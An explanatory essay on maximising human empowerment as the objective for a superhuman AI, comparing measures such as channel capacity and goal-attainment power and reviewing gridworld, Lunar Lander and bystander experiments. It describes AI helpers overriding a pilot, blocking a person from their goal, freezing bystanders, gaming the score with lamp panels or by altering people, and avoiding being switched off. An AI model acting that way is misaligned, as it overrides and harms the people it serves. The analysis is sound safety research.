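# What a superhuman AI would do if it maximised human empowerment

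## The objective and what has to be predicted

Empowerment, in artificial intelligence research, is a measure of how much an agent could change its surroundings by acting. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose way for an artificial agent to rank situations when nobody has given it a task. Other researchers later adapted the idea so that a machine would maximise the empowerment of the people near it instead of its own. Some of them recommend this as the goal for AI systems far more capable than people, partly because such an AI would not first have to find out what people want. Judging this recommendation requires predicting what the AI would do.

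### Channel capacity and the eight rooms

Sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more of nearly everything. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity behind all of these. It had to measure how many different results an agent can bring about, and how reliably, rather than how many actions are available to it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all lead to the same perceived result.

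Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, already had a suitable quantity. A channel is whatever carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly garbling it on the way. Its capacity is the largest amount of information about the sent signal that the received one can contain. Klyubin and colleagues let the agent's actions be the sent signal, its sensor reading some steps later the received one, and the world in between the channel. In symbols, with $A$ for a sequence of actions and $S'$ for what comes out at the end,

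$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

The term $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about $S'$ on average. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on the possible action sequences, so the result does not depend on which actions the agent usually takes.

Suppose a person can reach only one room in the next minute because every other door is locked. They end up there whatever they do, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If they can reliably reach either of two rooms, their choice settles one yes-or-no question about the future, and their empowerment is 1 bit. Eight rooms give 3 bits, and in general $k$ outcomes that the person can choose reliably give $\log_2 k$ bits. Going from eight rooms to sixteen therefore adds 1 bit, the same as going from one to two. Empowerment falls sharply when choices are unreliable.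 With two rooms and a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the wrong one, it drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. If a coin toss decides the room, it is 0, even though the person visits both rooms equally often.

Empowerment also depends on how far ahead one looks. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares, it can reach 5 squares in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on this grid, an agent near the box had up to 7.79 bits, because the box's final position now counted as a result too. An agent that could not perceive the box stayed at 5.93, because the original definition counts only what the agent can sense. Later work often uses the state of the world instead, so that empowerment means the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into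 later states of the world. Under either definition, empowerment falls to zero at death, because all actions then have the same effect.

### From one's own power to somebody else's

The agent that does the maximising need not be the one whose power the formula measures. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) compute the capacity from a person's actions to that person's senses, and the robot chooses its own actions to make this capacity large. In one of their simulations, the robot's favoured position is in front of a laser beam that blocks a person's way, although nobody programmed in the idea that people dislike being shut in.

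Much of the appeal of maximising empowerment is that the AI doesn't need to define harm or work out what a person wants. The Three Laws of the title are Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, the first of which forbids harm to humans. Salge and Polani object that a robot has no usable concept of harm. Even lawyers argue over what counts. A different line of research has the AI learn what a person wants by watching them, but wants change, and the same behaviour can fit several different sets of wants. An AI that maximises empowerment can unlock seven doors without knowing which room the person wants, and if they set out for the kitchen and decide halfway that they would rather read, the library is open too.

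The objective still requires some knowledge of people. According to Salge and Polani, the robot needs a way to identify humans, an idea of what they can do and perceive, and a model of what follows from their actions. The formula also counts only what a person could do, regardless of whether they ever do it or like it. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but never jumps.

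A human-empowerment objective is an instruction to an AI to maximise some measure of people's power, not its own. Salge and Polani treated their version as secondary to the robot's main job, and thought it best suited to short interactions with immediate consequences.

Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) dropped both restrictions. He writes that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us", because almost any long-term goal requires gaining power first. His AI predicts long-run futures with a superhuman model of the world, locates people in those futures, and steers towards the ones where those people have the most power.

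*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaced channel capacity with what could be called goal-attainment power, a measure of how many possible goals a person can reliably reach, given how they really behave. It combined this measure across people in a way that favours those with the least power, and tested the result in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a revised formula from explicit axioms and worked out its implications in several toy situations. The AI has no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. If a person can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty, the new measure again gives $\log_2 k$ bits, so with one goal per room the eight rooms are still worth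 3 bits. Both papers suggest that highly capable general-purpose systems built on such a measure might be safer than the alternatives, and both call for independent attempts to find flaws in the idea.

### What "superhuman" adds

Cannell's AI, and the systems that Heitzig and Potham have in mind at the end of their papers, are very different from the ones in the simulations. A useful idealisation is a superhuman optimiser, an AI that has a better world model, more available actions and a longer planning horizon than people, and that searches thoroughly enough to find plans close to the best possible. This idealisation separates what an objective rewards from what a particular program happened to find.

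A world model is the AI's representation of how the world, including people, responds to actions. Salge and Polani mostly assume that their robot already has an accurate model of its immediate surroundings, a room with a few obstacles. A superhuman model would predict how a particular person reacts to a particular argument, or what a town looks like twenty years after a change in its building code. The available actions differ as much, since the gridworld robot can walk, pick up a key and open a door, whereas a very capable AI could write software, hire people, design machines and talk anyone through a decision.

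Salge and Polani's examples look two or three steps ahead, and they say the method would need a massively longer horizon to weigh short-term losses against long-term gains. Heitzig and Potham's gridworld run used a discount factor of 0.99, which means that each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before it. An outcome a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, but an outcome a thousand steps away counts for less than a hundredth of one per cent. If a step were a day, that AI would give almost no weight to anything three years away.

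How thoroughly the AI searches also matters, though this is easier to overlook. In the five-step open grid, 3,125 action sequences lead to 61 squares. An ordinary computer can try every sequence, so a cleverer search would find nothing more. For larger worlds, Salge and Polani describe a robot that compares only the situations one move away. They say it is infeasible in general to compare every possible state of the world and then plan a route to the best one. The superhuman optimiser is by definition an AI that can do something close to this.

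### The helper that can rebuild the house

In the earlier example of eight rooms, suppose seven are locked and a household helper can only unlock a door, leave it alone or move about. The best plan for maximising the person's empowerment is to unlock every door and stay out of the doorways, which raises their empowerment from 0 bits to 3. A helper trained to please the person or keep them comfortable would do the same. In a house this small, these objectives all lead to the same behaviour, so someone watching the helper learns very little about which one it has.

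If the helper had tools, materials and a year, and the formula stayed the same, it might build an extension, which everyone would like. It might also partition the eight rooms into sixty-four cubicles, which would double the score to 6 bits but leave no space for a table. Or it could install a panel of ten switches, each with its own lamp, which would allow 1,024 patterns of light. Given time both to set the switches and to walk to a room, the person could then choose among 8,192 outcomes, or 13 bits. The helper would have to build 8,192 rooms to reach the same score with rooms alone. Over thirty years the staircase would also matter, because a broken hip would take away more of the person's options than any locked door. The helper might therefore replace the stairs, or it might make sure the person never goes near them.

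A superhuman optimiser might not build cubicles, since the extension may well score higher with a better measure or over a longer horizon. The first helper's good conduct with the doors is hardly evidence either way, because it never had access to the plans that the objectives would rank differently. One could tell the AI to ignore lamp patterns, but that requires knowing that people don't care much about them, and the objective was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

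A commenter on Cannell's essay made a related point. The commenter had a good everyday concept of empowerment but no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. The concept comes from ordinary cases of people helping people, and it is unclear how to extend it to strange ones. Cannell answered that he does not rely on a learned concept, because empowerment would be the AI's core objective from the start. That seems a fair answer, but it also means that the AI's behaviour would depend on which situations the formula, or its approximation, scores highest.

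An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps the agent reach another goal. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's gridworld fetches a key, opens a door and then steps aside, and they describe each step as an instrumental sub-goal that the robot found for itself in pursuit of more human power. For the helper with the building project, the instrumental goals would include money, materials and not being switched off halfway. None of these appears in the formula, so one has to derive them from the plans that score well.

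The Goodhart effect occurs when strongly optimising a measure makes it stop tracking what it was meant to track. The lamp panel is one example, and Cannell mentions another. If empowerment is measured only by effects on what a person senses, a mirror scores very well, because it shows every movement. He would measure effects on the state of the world instead, which solves the mirror problem but not the lamp problem. He is not very worried about the Goodhart effect in general, because he expects the long-run plans for most goals to involve gaining power anyway. Heitzig and Potham are more worried. They write that their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of 'power'". They therefore have the AI maximise only softly, which means that it chooses better-scoring actions with higher probability but does not always take the best one.

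A prediction therefore has to start with the choice of measure, since lamps may count under one definition of power and not under another. The small experiments come next because they show such an objective at work, followed by the theorems on power-seeking, which can apply to worlds too large to simulate. From there one can derive what high-scoring plans would contain where people have most at stake: whether the AI saves resources on their behalf instead of letting them spend, how far it goes to prolong their lives, what it does to their surroundings and to the people themselves, and how much power it gathers for itself. Those derivations mostly assume the measure is accurate, so it also matters how fast its errors grow as the optimisation gets stronger, and which limits on the AI would keep them small.

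## Choosing how to measure a person's power

A helper could let a person choose between two rooms, or it could toss a coin to decide where they go. Either way, the person could end up in either room. Whether the helper has any reason to prefer the free choice depends on the formula it maximises, and the formulas researchers have proposed differ in this case and in many others.

### Places someone could be, and places they can choose

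The crudest measure counts the states of the world that could follow from a person's actions after a fixed number of steps $T$, the horizon:

$$R_T(s)=\log_2\,\#\{s' : \text{at least one sequence of } T \text{ actions can lead from } s \text{ to } s'\}.$$

The logarithm only converts the count into bits. Counting takes little computation, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) mentions two projects, from 2020 and 2022, that used the diversity of reachable states as a stand-in for empowerment. But this measure counts states reached by chance as well as those the person chooses. The house with the coin gets 1 bit, the same as the house with the free choice, so a strong optimiser could raise the score by adding chance events to a person's life.

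Channel capacity gives no credit for accidents. Over a horizon of $T$ steps it is

$$E_T(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s_T\mid s).$$

The house with the coin now gets 0 bits. In a world without chance the two measures agree.

Because this formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, it can give a much higher value than random choice would. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picked at random, the mutual information between action and result would be about 0.08 bits. Capacity is 1 bit, because the maximisation puts half the probability on the one action that differs. A person with a hundred buttons, one of which does something different, therefore gets the full bit even if they have never noticed the difference.

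### Influence as people actually use it

Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum. They call their measure effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,I(a_t;\,s^{+}\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $s^{+}$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely than distant ones. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead $s^{+}$ tends to be (about 100 steps on average when $\gamma$ is 0.99) and how much each later term adds to the sum. The mutual information is based on how the person and the AI actually behave, partly because an AI can observe people's usual actions but has no samples of them acting in the most informative way possible.

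The measure therefore depends on the person's habits. Someone who always goes to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of 0 bits at that moment, even with every door open, because an action that was certain anyway carries no information. An AI could lock the library without lowering its score. It could also raise its score by making the person less predictable. Myers and colleagues consider the dependence on behaviour an advantage because the AI concentrates on the states people are heading for, whereas channel capacity would reward access to any state.

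They also prove that, if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of their effective empowerment. The theorem assumes that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their goal is equally likely to be any way of spreading reward over the states of the world.

The assumption about goals is strong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

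### Goals in place of states

Heitzig and Potham start from goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which it holds, such as all the states in which the person is in the library. Their 2026 paper first asks how capable the person is of attaining each goal:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and } g \text{ does not hold},\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

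The average runs over the possible next states $s'$, given that the person acts as they would if they had goal $g$, mistakes included, while the AI follows its own policy without knowing $g$. Capability is thus the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay by the discount factor $\gamma_h$. One person's goal-attainment power combines these capabilities:

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

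The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is the reliability parameter. How to add up power across people is a separate matter.

Most of the formula for $W$ follows from axioms. The labels of the goals must not matter, and power must rise continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher, and a goal that nobody can reach must add nothing. Together these axioms imply that power has the form $F(\sum_g f(C_g))$, with $F$ and $f$ both increasing. Heitzig and Potham also require power to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which makes $f$ curve upwards. If delaying all goals equally must never reverse a ranking, $f$ has to be a power of $C_g$ with an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from a last axiom, that the bits from two unrelated activities should add up.

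The axioms for capability are less restrictive. They require today's capability to depend on an average of some transformation of tomorrow's, which allows measures other than a discounted probability. Heitzig and Potham choose the discounted probability as the simplest form that fits the axioms, and call the choice pragmatic.

A choice between two certain outcomes gives a person 1 bit of power for any $\zeta$. If the choice is instead between two coins, each of which decides between a different pair of outcomes, the result depends on $\zeta$. Four goals then have a capability of one half each, so $\zeta=1$ would give 1 bit and $\zeta=2$ gives 0. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

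The axioms require only that $\zeta>1$, but Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta=2$, mainly for symmetry. Someone who can choose among eight rooms and be certain of getting their choice scores 3 bits. If a lottery assigns the room regardless of what they do, the score is $(1-\zeta)\times 3$ bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the person as all-powerful and nature as powerless in the first case, and the reverse in the second, so they think the two scores should be equally far from zero. Only $\zeta=2$ achieves this, giving 3 and −3. It also simplifies some formulas.

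The table below compares the measures for a person who has two rooms to choose between. The person tries each room half the time, except in the last row. The third column shows a single term of effective empowerment.

| Situation | Reachable states | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power, $\zeta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice always works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One attempt in ten ends in the wrong room | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
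| A coin decides | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The choice works, but the person always picks the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Power can be negative here because the only two goals are being in one room and being in the other. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps power at 0 or above.

### A menu for somebody who makes mistakes

*Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise. Channel capacity measures control in principle. So does POWER, the measure used in the theorems on power-seeking, because it assumes the best achievable performance. Goal-attainment power is meant to measure what people can actually do, but it is only as accurate as the AI's model of them.

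Heitzig and Potham show the difference with a menu. An AI decides how many options $k$ to offer, each option leads reliably to a different outcome, and the person wants one of them. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options with higher probability but sometimes choose badly. With a rationality $\beta$ of 3, they pick the dish they want about 20 times as often as any particular other dish ($e^3\approx 20.1$). The chance of getting the intended dish is

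$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1},$$

and so power is $\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 C$. A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. With $\zeta=2$ the numbers are:

| Dishes | Channel capacity (bits) | Chance of the intended dish | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 74% | 2.14 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 17% | 1.51 |
| 364 | 8.51 | 5% | 0.00 |
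| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2% | −1.36 |

An AI that maximises channel capacity would offer as many dishes as it could. Under goal-attainment power, the best menu has about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ dishes, which is 19 here, and a menu of 364 is no better than a single set meal. A menu of 1,000 scores −1.36, which is negative only because the present state is again left out as a goal. Including it would raise the score to 0.47, and the best menu would still have 19 dishes.

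The person gets the wrong dish nearly half the time with the nineteen-dish menu (third column), even though its size sounds sensible. This error rate results from the reliability parameter $\zeta$. With $\zeta=3$, the best menu has nine or ten dishes and the person succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. With $\zeta=1.1$, it has about 190 dishes and the person succeeds less than one time in ten. Setting $\zeta$ for its mathematical symmetry therefore also determines how many mistakes the AI will tolerate.

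A superhuman optimiser could change how the list is arranged as well as its length. A flat menu of 64 dishes scores 1.90 bits. Grouping the dishes under eight headings of eight raises the score to 3.51 bits, even though the person can now go wrong twice and chooses the heading less carefully than the dish. (Both figures ignore the small penalty for the extra step.) The realistic model thus rewards the AI for arranging choices well, which channel capacity does not. It also lets the AI raise the score by removing 981 dishes from a menu of 1,000, although somebody may have wanted one of them.

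Heitzig and Potham prove a relation between the measures for a single choice with uncertain results. If the goals are the individual outcomes, $\zeta=1$, and the person always picks the action most likely to succeed, goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel capacity. For larger $\zeta$, it is at least as large as

$$\max_{p(a)}\big[\,I(a;s')-(\zeta-1)\,H(s'\mid a)\,\big],$$

where $H(s'\mid a)$ is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known. In the house where one attempt in ten ends in the wrong room, this lower bound is 0.06 bits, well below the power of 0.70.

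The relation fails once the person makes enough mistakes. On the menu of 1,000 dishes, every order produces the right dish, so nothing is subtracted and the bound would be 9.97 bits, but the fallible person's power is −1.36. For longer sequences of choices, Heitzig and Potham offer only a conjecture. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction that does cover several steps. They show that high goal-attainment power guarantees a minimum channel capacity. If a person can reliably attain any of $N$ mutually exclusive goals, capacity is at least $\log_2 N$, though high capacity doesn't guarantee any ability to attain goals.

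### When the AI stands in the doorway

Suppose both rooms are unlocked, but the helper will step into the doorway whenever the person heads for the library. A floor plan shows two reachable rooms. A formula that works from the floor plan gives the helper 1 bit for a choice that it will never allow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by putting the AI's policy $\pi$ into the channel. If $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_r$ the AI's, the chance of each next state is

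$$p_{\pi}(s'\mid s,a_h)=\sum_{a_r}\pi(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r).$$

The library then no longer counts, and the score falls to 0. The capabilities that Heitzig and Potham define have the same property, because they average over what the AI would actually do.

Even so, an AI that maximises channel capacity may block a person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, a board of seven switches, and three steps in which to act. The AI can make either the goals or the switches respond to the person. If the switches respond, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which allows $8^3=512$ histories, or 9 bits. If the goals respond, the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An AI maximising channel capacity would therefore make the switches respond and block every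 goal the person might have. Losing the goals does lower capacity, but the switches add more than was lost. Goal-attainment power is 2 bits when the goals respond and minus infinity when they don't.

This is a constructed case. In 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations where every outcome was a possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that capacity and the minimum derived from goal-attainment power ranked situations similarly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.58. Most situations are less extreme than the constructed one, but a strong optimiser searches for the extreme cases.

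An option can also be useless because the person expects the AI to block it. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the modelled person assumes that the AI will do the worst thing it has not ruled out, and chooses accordingly. The person's power still depends on what the AI really does. If an AI would fetch any book on request but has not promised to, the person sees no point in asking. Once the AI commits to doing so, asking makes sense and the person's power rises. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the pessimistic assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism.

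### How far ahead the measure looks

A fixed horizon $T$ gives equal weight to every result a person can reach within it and no weight to later ones. If $T$ is one year, a result available on the last day counts as much as one available tomorrow, but a three-year degree adds nothing to anyone's power.

Under channel capacity, a longer horizon also strengthens the AI's preference for small, frequent changes. If the person at the switchboard has 30 steps instead of three, the switches are worth 90 bits and the goals only 6.92. Each further step multiplies the number of possible switch histories by eight but adds only four ways of reaching a goal.

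Discounting replaces the abrupt cutoff with a continuous decline, which can be steep. In goal-attainment power, the reliability parameter $\zeta$ applies to the discount as well as to the chance of success. With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and $\zeta=2$, a goal that the person is certain to attain in 100 steps adds only 0.13 to the sum, while an immediate one adds 1. If a step is a day, a goal that takes a year adds about 0.00065. In the score for the present moment, 1,500 goals that the person is certain to attain in a year therefore count for slightly less than one they can attain today. Heitzig and Potham use a separate discount factor for how much the AI cares about people's power at later times, so an AI can give a lot of weight to people's future power and still undervalue goals that take them a long time.

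### What follows for a strong optimiser

With a short horizon, the AI would favour things people can have soon. It would keep shops stocked and roads clear but neglect schools, because most of what a child could do in fifteen years falls beyond the horizon or counts for almost nothing. A long horizon makes schools worthwhile, but it can also justify restricting people for years if they gain enough additional options afterwards.

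If the formula assumes that people choose perfectly, the AI has no reason to label anything or teach anybody. Heitzig and Potham add that it would not ask people to confirm orders they may have given by mistake. A realistic model of human behaviour gives the AI reason to do all three, but it also rewards changing the person. Raising the diner's rationality from 3 to 4 enlarges the best flat menu from 19 dishes to 54 and increases power from 2.40 bits to 3.80. The gain is the same whether the AI uses lessons, a good night's sleep or a drug. A model meant to be realistic may also be inaccurate, and Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which the errors make people look more capable than they are.

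A formula that leaves out the AI's own policy can reward the AI for options it would stop people from using. Including the policy limits the score to options the AI would actually let people use. Of these, effective empowerment counts the ones people already use, while goal-attainment power counts every one that leads to a listed goal, even if nobody has tried it in years.

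## What small experiments show

In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment with assistants that guess the person's goal. They then tested the empowerment assistant with real people, which as far as they knew nobody had done successfully before.

### Trapped behind blocks

In their first test, a simulated person stands on a grid, shut in by blocks too heavy to push. The assistant can move blocks to neighbouring free squares, but it doesn't know where the person wants to go. It favours situations from which 1,000 randomly sampled trajectories end in many different arrangements of person and blocks. The rival assistants keep a list of candidate goals and update the odds as the person moves. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side:

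| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants fail by pushing a block onto the square the person wants. The person then waits beside it, which gives no new clue about the goal, so the assistant never corrects its mistake. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant maximising empowerment would clear the square. But it takes nearly twice as many steps as one guessing the goal from a short, correct list, and they recommend guessing where such a list exists.

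Games that need more cooperation gave similar results. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers for a simulated player called the leader. In one game, the leader can eat an apple only if the helper stands on another side of it. The researchers rewarded the helper for the unpredictability of the leader's next move, a quick substitute for counting options. When the helper acted at random, this score averaged 19 per cent of its maximum and the leader's normalised reward was 4 per cent. With a cooperative helper, the figures were 55 and 94 per cent. A helper trained on the score alone was about as useful as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the score protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward.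 Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the score gives feedback at every step, whereas the reward changes mainly when the leader is caught.

Another experiment used a non-spatial game in which a helper handed out three kinds of goods to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two kinds. With a helper that distributed goods at random, consumers failed to get what they wanted 34 per cent of the time. This fell to 8 per cent with a helper that knew their preferences, and to between 7 and 8 per cent with helpers that maximised choice.

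The assistants in these worlds can do little except help. The first assistant can only move blocks, and almost any way of raising its score also frees the person. In the apple and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the score from the leader's decision rule, so the helper could not misjudge the leader. A superhuman system would have to predict real people and would have many more ways to influence them. The substitute score would also be a poor guide for such a system, because a leader whose moves are all equally bad is as unpredictable as one whose moves are all equally good, and so gets the same maximum score.

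### The copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues ran their test with real people on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program shares the controls and replaces the player's input when it rates that input well below its own best choice. The copilot is rewarded for landing at the flags, but it isn't given their position and can infer it only from the player's last 20 inputs.

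One version of the copilot also received a bonus for empowerment. To limit computation, the program approximated empowerment at each moment by simulating ten random flights and measuring how widely their end points were scattered. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They also said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. They commented that it kept the craft steadier and gave them less control over the sideways thrusters.

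As Du and colleagues increased the weight of the bonus, the copilot gave more priority to keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They had tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and found that 0.001 worked best.

The doubled landing rate therefore comes from a copilot that was also rewarded for landing. An AI that maximised only human empowerment would have no landing reward, which puts it at the end of the scale where the copilot hovers. The bonus was also only loosely related to the player's power. It was higher when random thrust led to more scattered end points, and because the player and copilot steer the same craft, it could not separate the player's options from the copilot's.

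### A blocked corridor

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a second failure on a small grid, where they varied the horizon of the measure, called the look-ahead here. The leader wants an apple at the end of a dead-end passage. The passage is open, so the helper only has to stay out of the way. How far ahead the helper looks depends on the look-ahead and on the discount factor for the leader's options at later times.

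With a short look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper stands at the mouth of the passage and keeps the leader out. Few squares are within a step or two of a dead end, so a dead end scores low on the measure. With a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper moves to a distant square and the leader gets the apple. In a related scenario, the helper has to stand on a switch to hold a door open, and it does so only if the look-ahead is long enough or the discount factor is high enough.

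The helper that blocks the passage has a high discount factor, so it plans for the leader's distant future, but it scores each moment of that future by what the leader could reach almost at once. The high discount factor makes blocking more attractive, because the helper adds up the supposed benefit over a longer time. "Longer planning" could mean raising the discount factor or lengthening the look-ahead used in the score, but only a longer look-ahead fixed this problem.

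Even that did not work for every measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the assistant from *AvE* on the same grid with look-aheads of 1 to 12 steps, where 12 is effectively infinite for a grid this size. It left the passage free at 1 and 2 steps and blocked it from 3 to 12. It opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps, so it got both right only at 2. They suspect that its score mixes the helper's own options with the leader's. These results deserve some caution because they designed the competing method, though they used the original code.

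### Short horizon or wrong target?

Cannell attributes the copilot's hovering to the short horizon and the settings, but a critic in the comments under Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* thinks it shows that empowerment is not a safe target to maximise. In the essay, Cannell also attributes the blocked corridor to the short horizon.

If Cannell is right, a more capable copilot, with a better world model and a longer horizon, would land more readily, because a pilot who is safely on the ground can go on to do other things. The exact weight on empowerment would also matter less. If the critic is right, such a copilot would hover more steadily and become better at overriding the pilot.

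Lunar Lander cannot settle this, because the round ends at landing and the pilot has no further options. A longer horizon would only increase the amount of flying that the pilot gives up by landing. If the craft could refuel and take off again, or if the pilot could go home, a copilot with a long enough horizon would land. A fair test would keep the weight on empowerment high, add something to do after landing, and then lengthen the horizon. Du and colleagues describe the effect of changing the weight, but not of changing the horizon.

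The corridor also shows that Cannell's explanation depends on the leader being able to walk back out. The long look-ahead works there because going in doesn't reduce the leader's choices in the long run. Suppose the grid has 20 squares and a one-way door leads to an alcove of two, which holds the apple, the only thing the leader wants. Once inside, the leader permanently has only 1 bit of choice. Outside, with the helper in front of the door, the leader has 18 squares, or about 4.17 bits. A helper that plans for ten steps gains some 32 bits in total by blocking the door, and one that plans for a thousand gains about 3,170. A longer look-ahead therefore gives this helper a stronger incentive to keep the leader from the apple.

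So Cannell is probably right about actual landings, since people land to do something afterwards. The critic's worry applies when what a person wants permanently uses up their options. The hovering result is weak evidence for the critic because the bonus was so crude, but the one-way door would still be a problem if the measure were exact.

Cannell's appeal to the settings is less convincing. Du and colleagues found a good weight by counting successful landings, which they could do because they knew the pilots wanted to land. Someone who did not know this could not have told a good weight from a bad one.

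A later experiment looks better for Cannell. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 gridworld, a robot with a long horizon opened the door and then stepped aside, which the short-sighted helper at the corridor failed to do. But the robot was given a model of people at the start, and no strange plan available in that gridworld scored higher than opening the door. A superhuman optimiser would have to build its own model of people, and it would have many strange plans to compare.

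### Helping one person at another's cost

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, who can lose when the assistant helps the user. On a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, the user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears somewhere else once they reach it. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to help the user towards an inferred goal. Neither objective takes the bystander into account.

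Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted the layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
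| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could only push moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. A third left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never had to go there. The goal-inferring assistant used the most direct method, repeatedly freezing the bystander for three steps whenever they moved near the user.

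The last two rows are encouraging for someone who favours empowerment as an objective. Greater abilities went with less harm to bystanders, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. (The rise from 43 to 56 per cent between the first two rows is not statistically significant.) However, the 27 per cent depends on the program assuming, when it estimates the user's empowerment, that the bystander moves at random, when in fact the bystander walks towards a goal. Yang and colleagues think this assumption is why freezing the bystander seemed pointless. A superhuman assistant would model the bystander accurately and know exactly when the bystander was about to get in the user's way, so freezing could become useful again.

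The percentages also come from an unrepresentative sample of layouts, because the generator starts by blocking the user in with boxes. They count how often bystanders lose power, however small the loss. And the estimate that treats the bystander as random also treats the assistant as random, so it accounts for a box that is already in the way but not for the assistant's tendency to put one there.

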